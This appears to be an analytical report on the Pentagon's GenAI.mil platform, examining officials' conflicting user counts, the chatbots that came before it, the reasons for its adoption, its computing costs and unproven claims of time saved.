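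Six months later, on 22 September, James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said the department still planned to put frontier models, the most advanced AI models, on its secret network (SIPRNet) and its top-secret network (JWICS), Harper reported. He also added Special Access Programs to the plan, which are so sensitive that a top-secret clearance alone is not enough for access. Mazol gave no dates. At the end of November, Semper Admin Portal still listed higher classification levels as a planned feature, but it took that list from the January order and may not have updated it.

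Commercial models already run on classified systems, but through software other than GenAI.mil. Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models, including everything on the Maven Smart System, Vincent reported. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. By 2024, Marines could also use a general chatbot, the Army's CamoGPT, on the secret network at Level 6, according to the Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities*.

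The department knows how to run a language model on a secret network, but providing one to everyone on that network is harder. Breaking Defense called clearance for secret and top-secret data "a much higher hurdle" than the one GenAI.mil has passed. A document search would also have to enforce limits on who may see what, since a clearance does not entitle its holder to read every secret file. And each classified network would need its own computing power, because it cannot use servers from the unclassified side.

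### Computing capacity and cost

Stanley is worried about computing power on every network. At the same September conference he said, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He described the shortage as industry-wide and wanted the department to match the size of a model to the job more carefully, Harper reported.

Stanley wants to reduce the cost of inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs with every prompt, and it rises with the size of the model and the amount of text it reads and writes. Correcting the grammar of a short email takes very little computing. Answering a question about policy takes more, because the retrieved passages lengthen the prompt. A slow reasoning mode adds many pages of intermediate working, and an agent may call the model dozens of times to finish one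 task.

The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much computing GenAI.mil needs. If the same 1.7 million people moved from asking occasional questions to running agents all day, demand could multiply. The department's 2025 contracts with the AI companies also don't show what a prompt or a user costs. They are worth up to $200 million for each company, but that is a maximum and covers AI tools in general.

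The platform showed no sign of a capacity shortage in its first months. In February the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* claimed that the platform had been available 100% of the time since launch, and Dahut said there had been no delays. Stanley's warning was about what happens as AI spreads into more of the department's software.

His remedy partly conflicts with Hegseth's strategy. Smaller, older models are often good enough for routine paperwork and cost less to run, but Hegseth wants staff to have the newest models within a month of release. He also wants to base decisions about which tools keep their funding partly on usage. A manager who saved computing power by cutting unnecessary prompts would make GenAI.mil cheaper to run, but the lower usage would make it look less successful.

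## What does the figure of 1.7 million count?

The figure of 1.7 million almost certainly counts everyone who has used GenAI.mil at least once since it opened in December 2025. In September, a senior official said that only about half a million people use it nearly every day.

Officials have given the counts in press releases, testimony and conference talks, and have changed the wording almost every time. The earliest count in the table below comes from an unnamed Pentagon official, quoted eight weeks after the launch in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*. The April count comes from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary on Michael's staff, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The 1 May count is from the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*,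 and the count from the end of June is from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the count | Number and wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pentagon official, to DefenseScoop | "1.1 million unique users" |
| 9 February | Department of War, press release | "surpassed one million unique users" |
| 23 April | Glassman, to a conference (DefenseScoop's paraphrase) | More than 1.2 million discrete users |
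| 1 May | Department of War, press release | Over 1.3 million "have used the platform" |
| 14 May | Stanley, testimony to Congress | "over 1.2 million users" |
| May | Michael, in Tampa | About 1.5 million AI users |
| 12 June | Michael, at the Hudson Institute (DefenseScoop) | 1.5 million "using AI every day" |
| 26 June | CDAO, announcement | Over 1.6 million "have used GenAI.mil" |
| 30 June | Stanley, at an Amazon conference (Kelley) | Almost 1.7 million users |
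| 26 August | Michael, at the Breitbart event | 1.7 million using AI |
| 31 August | CDAO, announcing Grok | "over 1.7 million unique users" since launch |
| 22 September | James Mazol, Michael's deputy (Harper) | 1.7 million "have used GenAI.mil", about half a million of them "pretty much every day" |
| 24 September (date of report) | Stanley (Graham) | More than 2 million users in one week |

The figure Stanley gave Congress was lower than the one the department had published two weeks earlier, probably because his staff had prepared the written statement in advance. Michael's figure from Tampa is higher than the others from May. He may have had newer data or included people who use other AI software. Stanley testified that the Maven Smart System, for example, had more than 50,000 users, and the Army had kept some of its older AI models running alongside GenAI.mil.

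### Cumulative, weekly and daily users

A website's owner can count its users in several ways. Cumulative users are all the people who have used the site since it opened. Weekly active users are the people who used it in a particular week, and daily active users are those who used it on a particular day.

Suppose an office of ten people gets a chatbot in January. By the end of June, two people have never opened it, three have tried it once and never gone back, three use it every Monday, and two use it every working day. The office then has eight cumulative users and five weekly users. It has five daily users on Mondays and two on other working days. A manager could truthfully report that 80%, 50% or 20% of the office uses AI.

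In July, one of the two daily users stops using the chatbot, and one of the two people who had never opened it tries it once. The cumulative count rises to nine, but the number of weekly users drops to four the week after that. A cumulative count can rise while use falls, because it includes everyone who has stopped. It may also include people who have left the organisation. Unless the CDAO removes closed accounts, a soldier who tried GenAI.mil in January and left the Army in June is still counted in the 1.7 million.

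The word "unique", which the department has used several times, means only that each person counts once, however often they log in. A site can have unique users per day, per week or since it opened, so we can't tell from the word which period the figure covers. "Active" implies a period, but the CDAO doesn't give one when it lists "1 million unique active users" among its achievements for 2026.

OpenAI was even less precise in February, when it called GenAI.mil a platform "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". Roughly 3 million people had access, but the department's own count of users at the time was 1.1 million.

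### Why the count must be cumulative

The department's written announcements are fairly clear that the count is cumulative. On 1 May and 26 June, the department gave the number of people who "have used" the platform. When it added Grok on 31 August, it gave the number who had joined "since its launch nine months ago". That number was 1.7 million, the same number of people Michael had said were using AI five days earlier. His figure is therefore almost certainly cumulative too, although he used the present tense.

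Mazol's remark to the conference on 22 September is the best single piece of evidence, because he said that 1.7 million people "have used" GenAI.mil and then estimated how many of them were "power users". Harper's article opens with "the 1.7 million personnel who use" the platform, which makes a count of everyone who has tried the site sound like a count of current users.

At the Hudson Institute, however, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", DefenseScoop reported. Constantin (2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Rogelberg (2026) left out "every day" in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, writing that 1.5 million personnel, or 43% of the workforce, were using AI.

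Rogelberg's version is the safer one. Michael's 1.5 million falls between the totals given for people who "have used" the platform, which were 1.3 million on 1 May and 1.6 million on 26 June. If it were a daily figure, about nine in ten of the people who had ever logged in would have been using the site every day. No ordinary office product comes close to that. The number of daily users would also have had to fall by two-thirds by September, when Mazol put it at half a million while describing an "explosion" in use. Michael was speaking at a public event and most likely added "every day" loosely to a cumulative number.

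The number of prompts is also evidence against 1.5 million daily users. According to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), Michael's own office reported in a LinkedIn post that the platform had 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. The article appeared on 22 May, about 23 weeks after the platform opened, so users had averaged about 44 prompts each, or about two a week.

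If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt every working day, they would send 57 million in 38 working days. GenAI.mil took up to 115 working days to reach that total, so use on the scale Michael described cannot have been normal for most of that time. Nobody at the department reported a jump in use in the three weeks before he spoke, though the only later total, the CDAO's "tens of millions" of prompts for the first six months, is too vague to rule one out.

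### How firm is the half million?

Half a million is the most useful number the department has given, because it counts people who have made AI part of their work, but it is much less precise than the cumulative count. Mazol introduced it with "I would say" and described people who "seem to be using" generative AI nearly every day, which sounds like an estimate rather than a figure from a report. He did not say how many days a week a person must log in to qualify.

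The spring prompt total also suggests some caution. Spread over 115 working days, 57 million prompts come to about 500,000 a day. That would be one prompt each for half a million daily users, and most people who open a chatbot send several. If a typical user sent five prompts on each day of use, GenAI.mil had about 100,000 users on an average working day between December and May.

The figure of five is an assumption, and use may well have grown over the summer. Agent building only began in March, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived three weeks before Mazol spoke. His estimate could be right for September, but that would mean daily use had grown severalfold since the spring, while the cumulative count rose from 1.3 million to 1.7 million.

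Mazol did not break down the other 1.2 million. Some may use the platform every week, which may be as often as their work requires, while others may have opened it only once. None of the department's announcements defines a "user", so it is unclear whether a person has to send a prompt to be counted.

### More than 2 million in one week?

Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham reported Stanley's figure of more than 2 million users in one week. That conflicts with Mazol's cumulative figure, because everyone who used the platform that week also counts toward the total since launch. If 2 million people did log in during one week in September, Mazol's number was too low by at least 300,000.

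Mazol may have quoted an old total, as Stanley did in testimony in May. The figure also changed suspiciously little. Stanley gave almost 1.7 million on 30 June, and Mazol was still giving that number twelve weeks later, although the count had grown by about 400,000 in May and June. But the department published "over 1.7 million" as a current figure on 31 August. If that figure was accurate, some 300,000 people must have joined within about three weeks.

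ChatGPT and Grok, which were added on 31 August, could have attracted these users. Many staff probably knew ChatGPT from home and had no interest in Gemini, and the publicity would have brought back some people who had given up on the site. But new arrivals cannot explain the conflict by themselves, because they would also appear in the cumulative total, so Mazol's figure must still have been out of date.

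Even with both explanations together, 2 million people in a single week is hard to believe. That is two-thirds of a workforce of 3 million. The department has about 2.1 million active-duty troops and civilian employees, and most of the Guard and reserves are not on duty in a given week. Some of the users would be contractors, but a very large part of the full-time workforce would still have had to log in during the same week, including recruits in basic training and crews at sea.

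The 2 million is more likely a count of something other than people. Half a million people who log in four days a week produce 2 million log-ins, which matches Mazol's estimate almost exactly. Or the CDAO may have added up the users of each product. Since 31 August, a person who tried Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok in the same week could have been counted three times. Both explanations are guesses, because in Graham's account Stanley spoke of "users". Unless the CDAO explains how it got the number, it is not safe to treat it as 2 million different people or as proof that the cumulative count has passed 2 million.

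### Compared with other American workers

Whether half a million daily users is a lot depends on how much other people use AI at work. Rogelberg cites a Census Bureau survey in which 19.5% of US companies were using AI in May, when the department's figure was 43%. The two percentages can't be compared directly because the Census figure is a share of companies, so a company with ten users counts the same as one with ten thousand.

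A better comparison is the polling company Gallup's survey of individual employees, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Its figures are for the third quarter of 2026, the same period as Mazol's.

| | Department, if workforce is 3.5 million | Department, if workforce is 3 million | US employees (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, or nearly every day | 14% | 17% | 16% |
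| Widest measure of use | 49% | 57% | 53% |

The department's widest measure counts people who have used AI at least once since December 2025, while Gallup's counts those who use it at least a few times a year. On both rows, the department looks about average for an American employer.

The similarity is partly luck, since the two sources collect their data differently. Gallup relies on what people remember and are willing to admit, and its respondents can include any AI tool they use at work, even one on their own phone. The department's count presumably comes from the platform's log-in records, which cover only one website. An analyst who works all day with the AI in Maven but never opens GenAI.mil would be a daily user in Gallup's survey but would not appear in the department's count.

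The department's widest measure is also easier to meet than Gallup's. It counts anyone who visited once in nine months, but a single use would not fit Gallup's "a few times a year". If the department asked Gallup's question, its 49% or 57% would probably fall, though including people who use only other AI tools would offset some of the drop.

The department may be doing better on daily use than the table suggests, because it includes part-time Guard members and reservists, few of whom could use a military website nearly every day. If all of the half million were active-duty troops and civilian employees, they would make up about 24% of that group, well above Gallup's 16%. An unknown number are contractors, however, so the true share is lower. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he did not expect every employee to use the platform, because "we have a lot of mechanics, we got a lot of people turning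 wrenches", but many other American workers also have manual jobs, so this alone does not set the department apart.

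## How large was the rise, and what caused it?

Michael's numbers, 1.7 million users against "less than 70,000" before, imply that AI use in the department grew about 24-fold. A fairer comparison is with NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot that closed at the end of December 2025, and it gives growth of about 2.4-fold. An Air Force spokesperson said that month that 700,000 people across the department had used NIPRGPT, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. That figure and the 1.7 million both appear to be cumulative. Michael's 70,000 cannot be a count of the same kind, because NIPRGPT alone had reached ten times as many people.

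### The disputed starting point

Officials have given the starting figure as 80,000 more often than 70,000, which makes the rise 21-fold, but they have given three different dates for the 80,000. Harper reported Mazol as saying that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. In Tampa, Michael said the figure was from before he took his job in May 2025. The War Department (2026) reported this as a rise of 1,775%, which is 1.42 million additional users divided by 80,000. At the Hudson Institute, Michael dated the 80,000 to December 2025, according to DefenseScoop.

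If all three dates for the 80,000 figure were right, AI use would not have grown during 2025, while NIPRGPT was on its way to 700,000 users. The figure was already too low as a count of people who had tried AI before the earliest of those dates. NIPRGPT passed 80,000 users within three months of opening in June 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months*). By August 2025, the Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, had another 75,000 users (Comanse, 2025, *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*).

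Reporters have understood the 80,000 in different ways. Constantin wrote that GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at launch and grew quickly once the department added Gemini, but GenAI.mil included Gemini from the first day, and Michael was talking about AI users in general. Rogelberg thought the 80,000 were staff who used commercial AI tools. That would explain the gap if officials had left out NIPRGPT because a government laboratory built it. Mazol's account makes this unlikely, because he linked the 80,000 to "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which built NIPRGPT, and from "other places".

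Officials may instead have meant active users. The department's account of the Tampa event gives "an average of about 80,000 AI-users", and an average makes sense for active users but not for a cumulative count. A figure of 70,000 or 80,000 active users across all the tools is also believable. In early 2025 around 4,000 people used CamoGPT each day, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*. That is about 5% of the 75,000 users it had a few months later. The same share of NIPRGPT's 700,000 users would be about 35,000 people a day, and a weekly or monthly count would be higher.

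In that case, the 24-fold rise comes from comparing active users at the start with cumulative users at the end. Comparing the 80,000 with Mazol's half million near-daily users gives a rise of about six times. The true rise would be larger if the 80,000 were monthly users, and smaller if Mazol's estimate was too high.

The 80,000 figure may instead come from the laboratory's own announcement in September 2024 and have stayed in officials' briefing notes long after it was out of date. The match between the two numbers is suspicious. No official has said which tools the 80,000 covers or over what period, and Michael's quoted August remarks did not explain why the figure had dropped below 70,000.

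The 700,000 figure also has weaknesses. It covers NIPRGPT's whole "development and pilot phase", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, and the Air Force did not say what a person had to do to count as a user. The Air Force also had a reason to make its experiment look popular.

Even so, the two totals together give a minimum for the real growth. If all 700,000 NIPRGPT users moved to GenAI.mil, 1 million of the 1.7 million had still never used NIPRGPT. Some of those had used the Army's tools, but published counts put that group at fewer than 100,000 people. About 900,000 people therefore used an official AI chatbot for the first time, a large change for any employer in nine months. This estimate depends on Army counts from 2025, which may have grown since.

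### The tools that came before

NIPRGPT took its name from NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched it as an "experimental bridge" to commercial products. Anyone in the Air Force or Space Force with a Common Access Card, including civilians and contractors, could register for free. Personnel from the other services could use it too. Users mostly summarised documents, drafted text and wrote code.

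The laboratory never meant to keep NIPRGPT permanently. Amanda Bullock, its head of AI, called the chatbot "a research experiment" in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* and hoped that commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. NIPRGPT was partly meant to teach people how to use such tools before they arrived. If that worked, it explains some of GenAI.mil's early success.

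The Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks on 17 April 2025. It could do so because each US military network's commander decides which risks to accept and need not honour another service's security approval. Gabriel Chiulli, the technology chief of the Army's cloud agency, explained the decision in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force’s AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*. An Army survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He thought the many disclaimers on NIPRGPT's home page would confuse soldiers about what they were allowed to do, and he wanted the Army to be able to retrieve chatbot records when someone had a legal right to see them. He also worried about cost, since the Air Force might stop paying for the other services. He said guidance alone would not have been enough, because soldiers will use whatever is useful if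 they can reach the website.

Weeks later the Army opened a replacement, the Army Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. It runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that lets users choose among models from several companies. The Workspace gained about 19,000 users in under 45 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). The CDAO then helped pay to extend it to the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

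The early growth was partly due to free access, which lasted 30 days. After that, users needed a token from their organisation to continue, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The Army had bought a limited supply of tokens, and units that wanted more had to pay. So by the summer of 2025, soldiers had lost the free chatbot, and many had to ask their unit for access to the new one.

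CamoGPT was still available to them. The Army's AI Integration Center began developing it in 2023 and put it into use in spring 2024. A small team ran published models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. In August 2025, CamoGPT could not yet access the internet.

The Coast Guard had its own chatbot as well, called Ask Hamilton. DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* described in January 2026 what the services planned to do with these tools now that GenAI.mil was open:

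| Tool | Service | What happened after GenAI.mil opened |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | Closed on 31 December 2025 |
| CamoGPT | Army | Kept for research and testing agents |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army | Kept, with more than 23 approved models |
| Ask Hamilton | Coast Guard | Kept and under further development |

A month later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* called GenAI.mil the department's only approved AI platform. That was wrong if the Army kept to its plans. Of the services, the Air Force gave up its own tool most completely. It had intended to run NIPRGPT into 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened, the service gave users three weeks to move their work to that platform or another approved system. It provided no export tool, and users lost their chat histories.

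### The launch of 9 December 2025

Most staff learned about GenAI.mil from a pop-up on their work computers. It showed a logo, a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in his office wondered whether an adversary had hacked them (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*, 2025). Others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to an official account (Lopez, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, 2025). Staff had good reason to hesitate, because their employer had warned them about strange links for years.

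Posters around the Pentagon showed Hegseth pointing at the viewer like Uncle Sam in the old recruiting picture. He also sent a message telling everyone to log in and learn the tool, and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, described the message as a memorandum to the department's personnel.

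In the following week, DefenseScoop interviewed current and former personnel, most of them anonymously, and many complained that they had no idea how they were supposed to use the tool. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said it had "literally been shoved into our face" without training, and he decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for. Others wanted to know who could read their prompts. The CDAO had promised free training in its launch announcement, and Lopez gave the address of an online course, but this help had not reached these people.

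A defense official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, the chatbot it was replacing. The official also objected that Gemini used stored web pages by default, and that an average user would not know to turn this off.

Other users were pleased. An infantry corporal who had used only public chatbots wrote his company's standard procedures with GenAI.mil and said the tool covered things he hadn't considered. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the better models the department had given him, if not the best. Several people in ordinary units said they or their colleagues were trying an official chatbot for the first time, which fits the estimate of several hundred thousand newcomers.

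All the services except the Coast Guard later issued their own instructions. According to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, the Marine Corps named GenAI.mil the preferred AI platform in a force-wide message in January. The Army, Air Force and Space Force followed in social media posts in the last week of that month. On 2 February, a Navy spokesperson called it "the mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy.

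The Navy's wording is close to an order, while a social media post isn't binding. Most of these statements also came too late to have influenced many of the 1.1 million people who had used GenAI.mil by 2 February.

### Why so many people joined

The AI strategy did not start the rise either. Hegseth signed it on 9 January, a month after GenAI.mil opened, and the platform reached 1.1 million users only 24 days later. The department published no count for early January, so some users may have joined because of the strategy. But the strategy was addressed to senior leaders, and every employee had already received Hegseth's December message.

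About two-thirds of the 1.7 million users had therefore joined within eight weeks of the launch, at an average of 20,000 a day. NIPRGPT had averaged about 1,200 new users a day over its lifetime. After 2 February, GenAI.mil's growth slowed to roughly that rate until late April, when DefenseScoop (2026) reported just over 1.2 million users. Any explanation has to account for both the sudden start and the long slowdown that followed.

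Michael's explanation is that staff had lacked access to AI and clear rules on what they could do with it. "It wasn't really clear where to go for it", he said at the Hudson Institute. Staff already knew from their private lives what AI could do, so the department "just put it in front of them". It then studied what people used the tools for and shared those examples with other offices.

He is right that access had been poor, particularly in the Army, where soldiers faced a block on NIPRGPT and needed tokens for the Workspace. GenAI.mil was on every desktop, and users did not need to register or secure funding. But he exaggerates when he says that AI "just wasn't available at work", since hundreds of thousands of people had already used it there.

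The part about clear rules is harder to accept, because users complained in December about the lack of them and more than a million people logged in anyway. One clear rule did help. It allowed staff to enter controlled unclassified information, which some of those who spoke to DefenseScoop mentioned as an advantage. NIPRGPT's users had faced confusing disclaimers about entering such information, if Chiulli's description was fair.

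Michael doesn't mention that the head of the department had told everyone to use the tool, both on their own screens and in writing. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that this launch felt different because it came with a department-wide mandate, whereas earlier programmes had felt optional. Such an order would produce the pattern in the numbers, with a rush of people logging in to comply and then a lull. It would also help explain why users averaged only about two prompts a week through the spring.

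The pressure to use GenAI.mil had limits. The Air Force leader who refused to use it said he did not feel forced to, and nobody in the December interviews described being punished for not using it. Pent-up demand could also explain the pattern, since people who had been waiting for a good chatbot would have signed up at once. Publicity and compulsion are hard to separate, because a pop-up with an order to use a tool also makes people aware of it.

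How much the closure of NIPRGPT contributed depends on how many people were already using AI, which is disputed. NIPRGPT's users had to leave by 31 December, in the middle of GenAI.mil's fastest growth. If most of the 700,000 were still active, they could have made up well over half of the first 1.1 million, and much of the early rise was people switching from one official chatbot to another. If only about 80,000 people were still using AI, as Michael's account implies, the closure moved few people and the growth was mostly new. The second case seems more likely, because many of the 700,000 had probably tried NIPRGPT only once or twice, and soldiers on Army networks had been cut off from it since April. Even in the first case, at least 400,000 of the 1.1 million had never used NIPRGPT.

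Private use of ChatGPT explains why so many staff could start without training, but not why official use jumped in December, since people had been using it at home throughout 2025. Some had also been using public chatbots for military paperwork, according to DefenseScoop's sources, and for them GenAI.mil replaced a tool they should not have been using at work. That switch improved the department's security, but it appears in Michael's figures as growth in AI use because his starting point is unlikely to include unapproved tools.

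Most likely, easy access and Hegseth's order together brought in the first million users, most of whom already had some idea of what a chatbot was for. The official explanation attributes too much of the rise to the rules and too little to the order. A breakdown of users by service would help test this. The Coast Guard had access but does not answer to Hegseth, the Army kept its other tools, and the Air Force lost its own. If a similar share of people used GenAI.mil in all three, access would be the best explanation. Much lower use in the Coast Guard would suggest the order mattered more, although Ask Hamilton would account for some of the difference.

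None of this explains the second burst of growth, when the total rose by about 400,000 in May and June. The launch had been five months earlier, and ChatGPT and Grok were not yet available on the platform. Staff had been able to build agents since March, and the shared examples Michael described may have persuaded colleagues to try the platform. Officials have not given a specific reason for the increase.

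## Does it save time, and is the work reliable?

GenAI.mil probably saves staff time on drafting and summarising, but the Pentagon has not published measurements of how much time it saves or how often the work contains mistakes. The public evidence consists mostly of examples that officials chose. Better evidence comes from trials in the British civil service, where the savings varied greatly by task and employees sometimes misjudged how much time they had saved.

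### What staff use it for

Most of the known uses are ordinary office work. Constantin reported that, besides job descriptions, Michael has mentioned summaries of meeting notes and budgets. Staff have also been able to search the department's policies on the platform since June. Staff Sergeant Shavon Scott, a contracting officer at Fort Hood in Texas, uses generative AI in her contract work, according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop. The Navy's construction command says it trains its Washington staff to use GenAI.mil for correspondence and performance work statements, which set out what a contractor must achieve. The travel forms example is less certain because it dates from the day ChatGPT arrived, before staff had had time to use it much.

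Officials have reported time savings in a few cases. Nextgov/FCW got the first two in this table from the department's chief data officer and his team. The third is in Collins (2026), *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, and the fourth is in the U.S. Army's *Army business systems team earns top honors from Department of War*.

| Who | Task | Claimed saving |
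|---|---|---|
| Navy Recruiting Command | Building a database to manage personnel and accounts | From several years to three months, and about 10 weeks of labour a year |
| A Defense Logistics Agency laboratory | Drafting statements of work | "From weeks to hours" |
| Units at Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Not named | From days to minutes |
| An Army business systems team | Planning future software | More than 80% of the time |

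The Navy's 10 weeks a year is the most believable of these figures because it is specific and modest, equal to about a fifth of one employee's time. The "several years" is less believable because it must be a guess about how long the database would have taken without AI. The laboratory's director finished the paperwork fast enough to help secure $1 million in last-minute funding, a benefit not measured in hours saved. The Army team used language models, but the Army did not name GenAI.mil as the tool in its account.

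The Fort Bragg claim comes from the GenAI.mil Task Force, a CDAO team led by Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh. The team sends technical experts into military units to find ways AI could speed up their work. For this project, they worked with the 82nd Airborne Division and its parent headquarters, the XVIII Airborne Corps. Michael's office announced the result in a LinkedIn post. Collins does not name any of the tasks that shrank from days to minutes.

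Even if the claim is accurate, a unit with AI specialists will get more out of the software than a clerk working alone. Some of the division's savings also come from other software. Since October, one of its intelligence battalions has used AI tools it built in the Maven Smart System to combine records on personnel, equipment and property, and its leaders told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce staff work.

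### Reports to Congress

Michael's most striking example is a report to Congress that takes five hours with AI instead of 200. At the Hudson Institute in June, he spoke as an imaginary employee who loads "all the papers" into the AI and has it draft an annual report. He did not name a report or an office, so the figures are best treated as an illustration, though he may have had a real case in mind.

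Glassman, from Michael's staff, had told a similar story in April. One of his teams owed Congress a report but had fewer people to write it after a resignation programme. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years", DefenseScoop reported. Glassman did not identify the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it.

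Neither official said how long the staff spent checking the draft. Michael's five hours might cover the whole job or only the time needed to get a first version. The difference matters a great deal:

| Hours spent checking and correcting | Total hours with AI | Saving on 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97.5% |
| 25 | 30 | 85% |
| 95 | 100 | 50% |
| 195 | 200 | None |

Reviewing a long report could plausibly take 25 hours, which is how long a reviewer would need to trace 300 factual statements to their sources at five minutes each. The time saved would still be large, so Michael's basic point could be right even if his number is wrong.

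The other unknown is what the 200 hours consist of. Besides writing an official report, staff collect figures from other offices, settle disagreements about them and get approval from lawyers and senior officials. An AI tool does little to shorten a wait for another office's data. Three members of a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division described a comparable case for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise, an AI tool turned a transcript of their discussion into a first draft of an operations order in half an hour, but each complete order took about 23 hours.

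To confirm that AI saves time, the department would have to time the whole process, including the checking, for similar reports written with and without AI. It would also have to count the mistakes that reviewers corrected and those that readers found after delivery. To learn whether the reports had become more or less useful, it would need to ask the congressional staff who receive them rather than rely on the team's opinion of its own work.

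Even if Michael's example is accurate, savings like it would free few people. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cited by Rogelberg. If every report took 200 hours and AI cut each to five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year. That is the work of about 130 full-time employees in a workforce of nearly three million. Some reports surely take much longer than 200 hours, but the total savings would have to be many times larger to make a noticeable difference to the department.

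### Should AI draft them?

Supporters can point out that the work is repetitive. An annual report often follows last year's structure and updates its figures, which suits a language model with the right documents. Collins relays Michael's view that automating the work frees staff for higher-value tasks. Glassman's more immediate reason was that his team was short of people and he was not willing to tell Congress it would get no report. A checked AI draft that arrives on time is better for lawmakers than no report.

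The argument against using AI to write these reports is that Congress requires them partly to make officials examine a programme and put their conclusions on record. An official who writes that a project is on schedule has a reason to find out whether it is. A model working from uploaded papers can repeat last year's optimistic sentence without anyone checking it, and can leave out a problem that none of the papers mentions.

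Constantin considers the risk of such uses relatively low because a human reviewer can catch a misquoted statistic. That requires a reviewer who has the time and knows the subject. But a team that turns to AI because it has lost staff has fewer people to check the work, and the more of the 200 hours it saves, the less time it leaves for review.

The two arguments apply to different parts of a report. A model can safely assemble tables, descriptions and background if someone checks them. The officials responsible for a programme should judge whether it is working, and should write that judgment before they see a draft. If a report contains no such judgments and a model can produce it entirely from papers the department already has, Congress might do better to ask for the data instead.

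### How many of the agents do people use?

The department has also cited the number of agents as a sign of progress. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that staff had made more than 103,000 by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool for building them arrived (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). The most popular agents drafted routine staff documents, such as reports on the lessons of an operation or estimates of what an operation would require.

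The same official also gave usage figures, which are more informative. Staff had run agents in 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. They were now running about 180,000 sessions a week, so the average agent was used fewer than twice a week.

Most agents probably had less use than that, because a popular one can have thousands of sessions a week. If just 50 agents had 2,000 sessions each, they would account for 100,000 of the 180,000, and the other 103,000 or so agents would share the remaining 80,000, less than one session each. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most 180,000 people could have been using agents each week, or about 15% of the 1.2 million who had tried the platform by then.

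Weekly use may already have been falling. The 1.1 million sessions over five weeks averaged about 220,000 a week, well above the 180,000 the official gave as the current rate. People may have built and tested an agent when the tool was new and then stopped using it.

Later figures make it less clear how much the agents are used. In May, CDO Magazine cited a LinkedIn post by Michael's office that put total agent sessions at more than 870,000. A running total cannot fall from 1.1 million to 870,000, so the post must have used an older number or a narrower definition. In June the CDAO raised its count of agents to "hundreds of thousands" but gave no matching count of sessions. If there were 200,000 agents by then and weekly use had stayed at its April level, the average agent would have had less than one session a week.

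An agent can be useful even if it is rarely used, such as one built for a quarterly budget report. But agents take little effort to make, and the count includes tests, duplicates and abandoned attempts unless the CDAO removes them. The number of agents that at least ten people had used in the past month would be a much better measure. In September, Stanley said the department was considering how to change the way it fits agents into its work, Harper reported.

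### What has the department measured?

The department does not appear to have published an error rate for GenAI.mil, a controlled comparison of work done with and without it, or results from the impact metrics that Hegseth ordered in January. Constantin noted in June that the department had disclosed no accuracy figures or internal assessment of quality. It did not respond to a request for comment from Rogelberg, who wrote that the "jury is out" on whether the work was any good. A week later, the CDAO claimed in an announcement that tasks had been cut from months to days, but it did not supply the missing data. The CDAO may have unpublished metrics.

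Glassman doubts that "cold, hard metrics" will be possible for every gain. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word. His doubt is reasonable for the department as a whole, because new software, staff cuts and a war have all changed the workload at once. Timing a single task is much easier, and the Navy has asked its people to do that.

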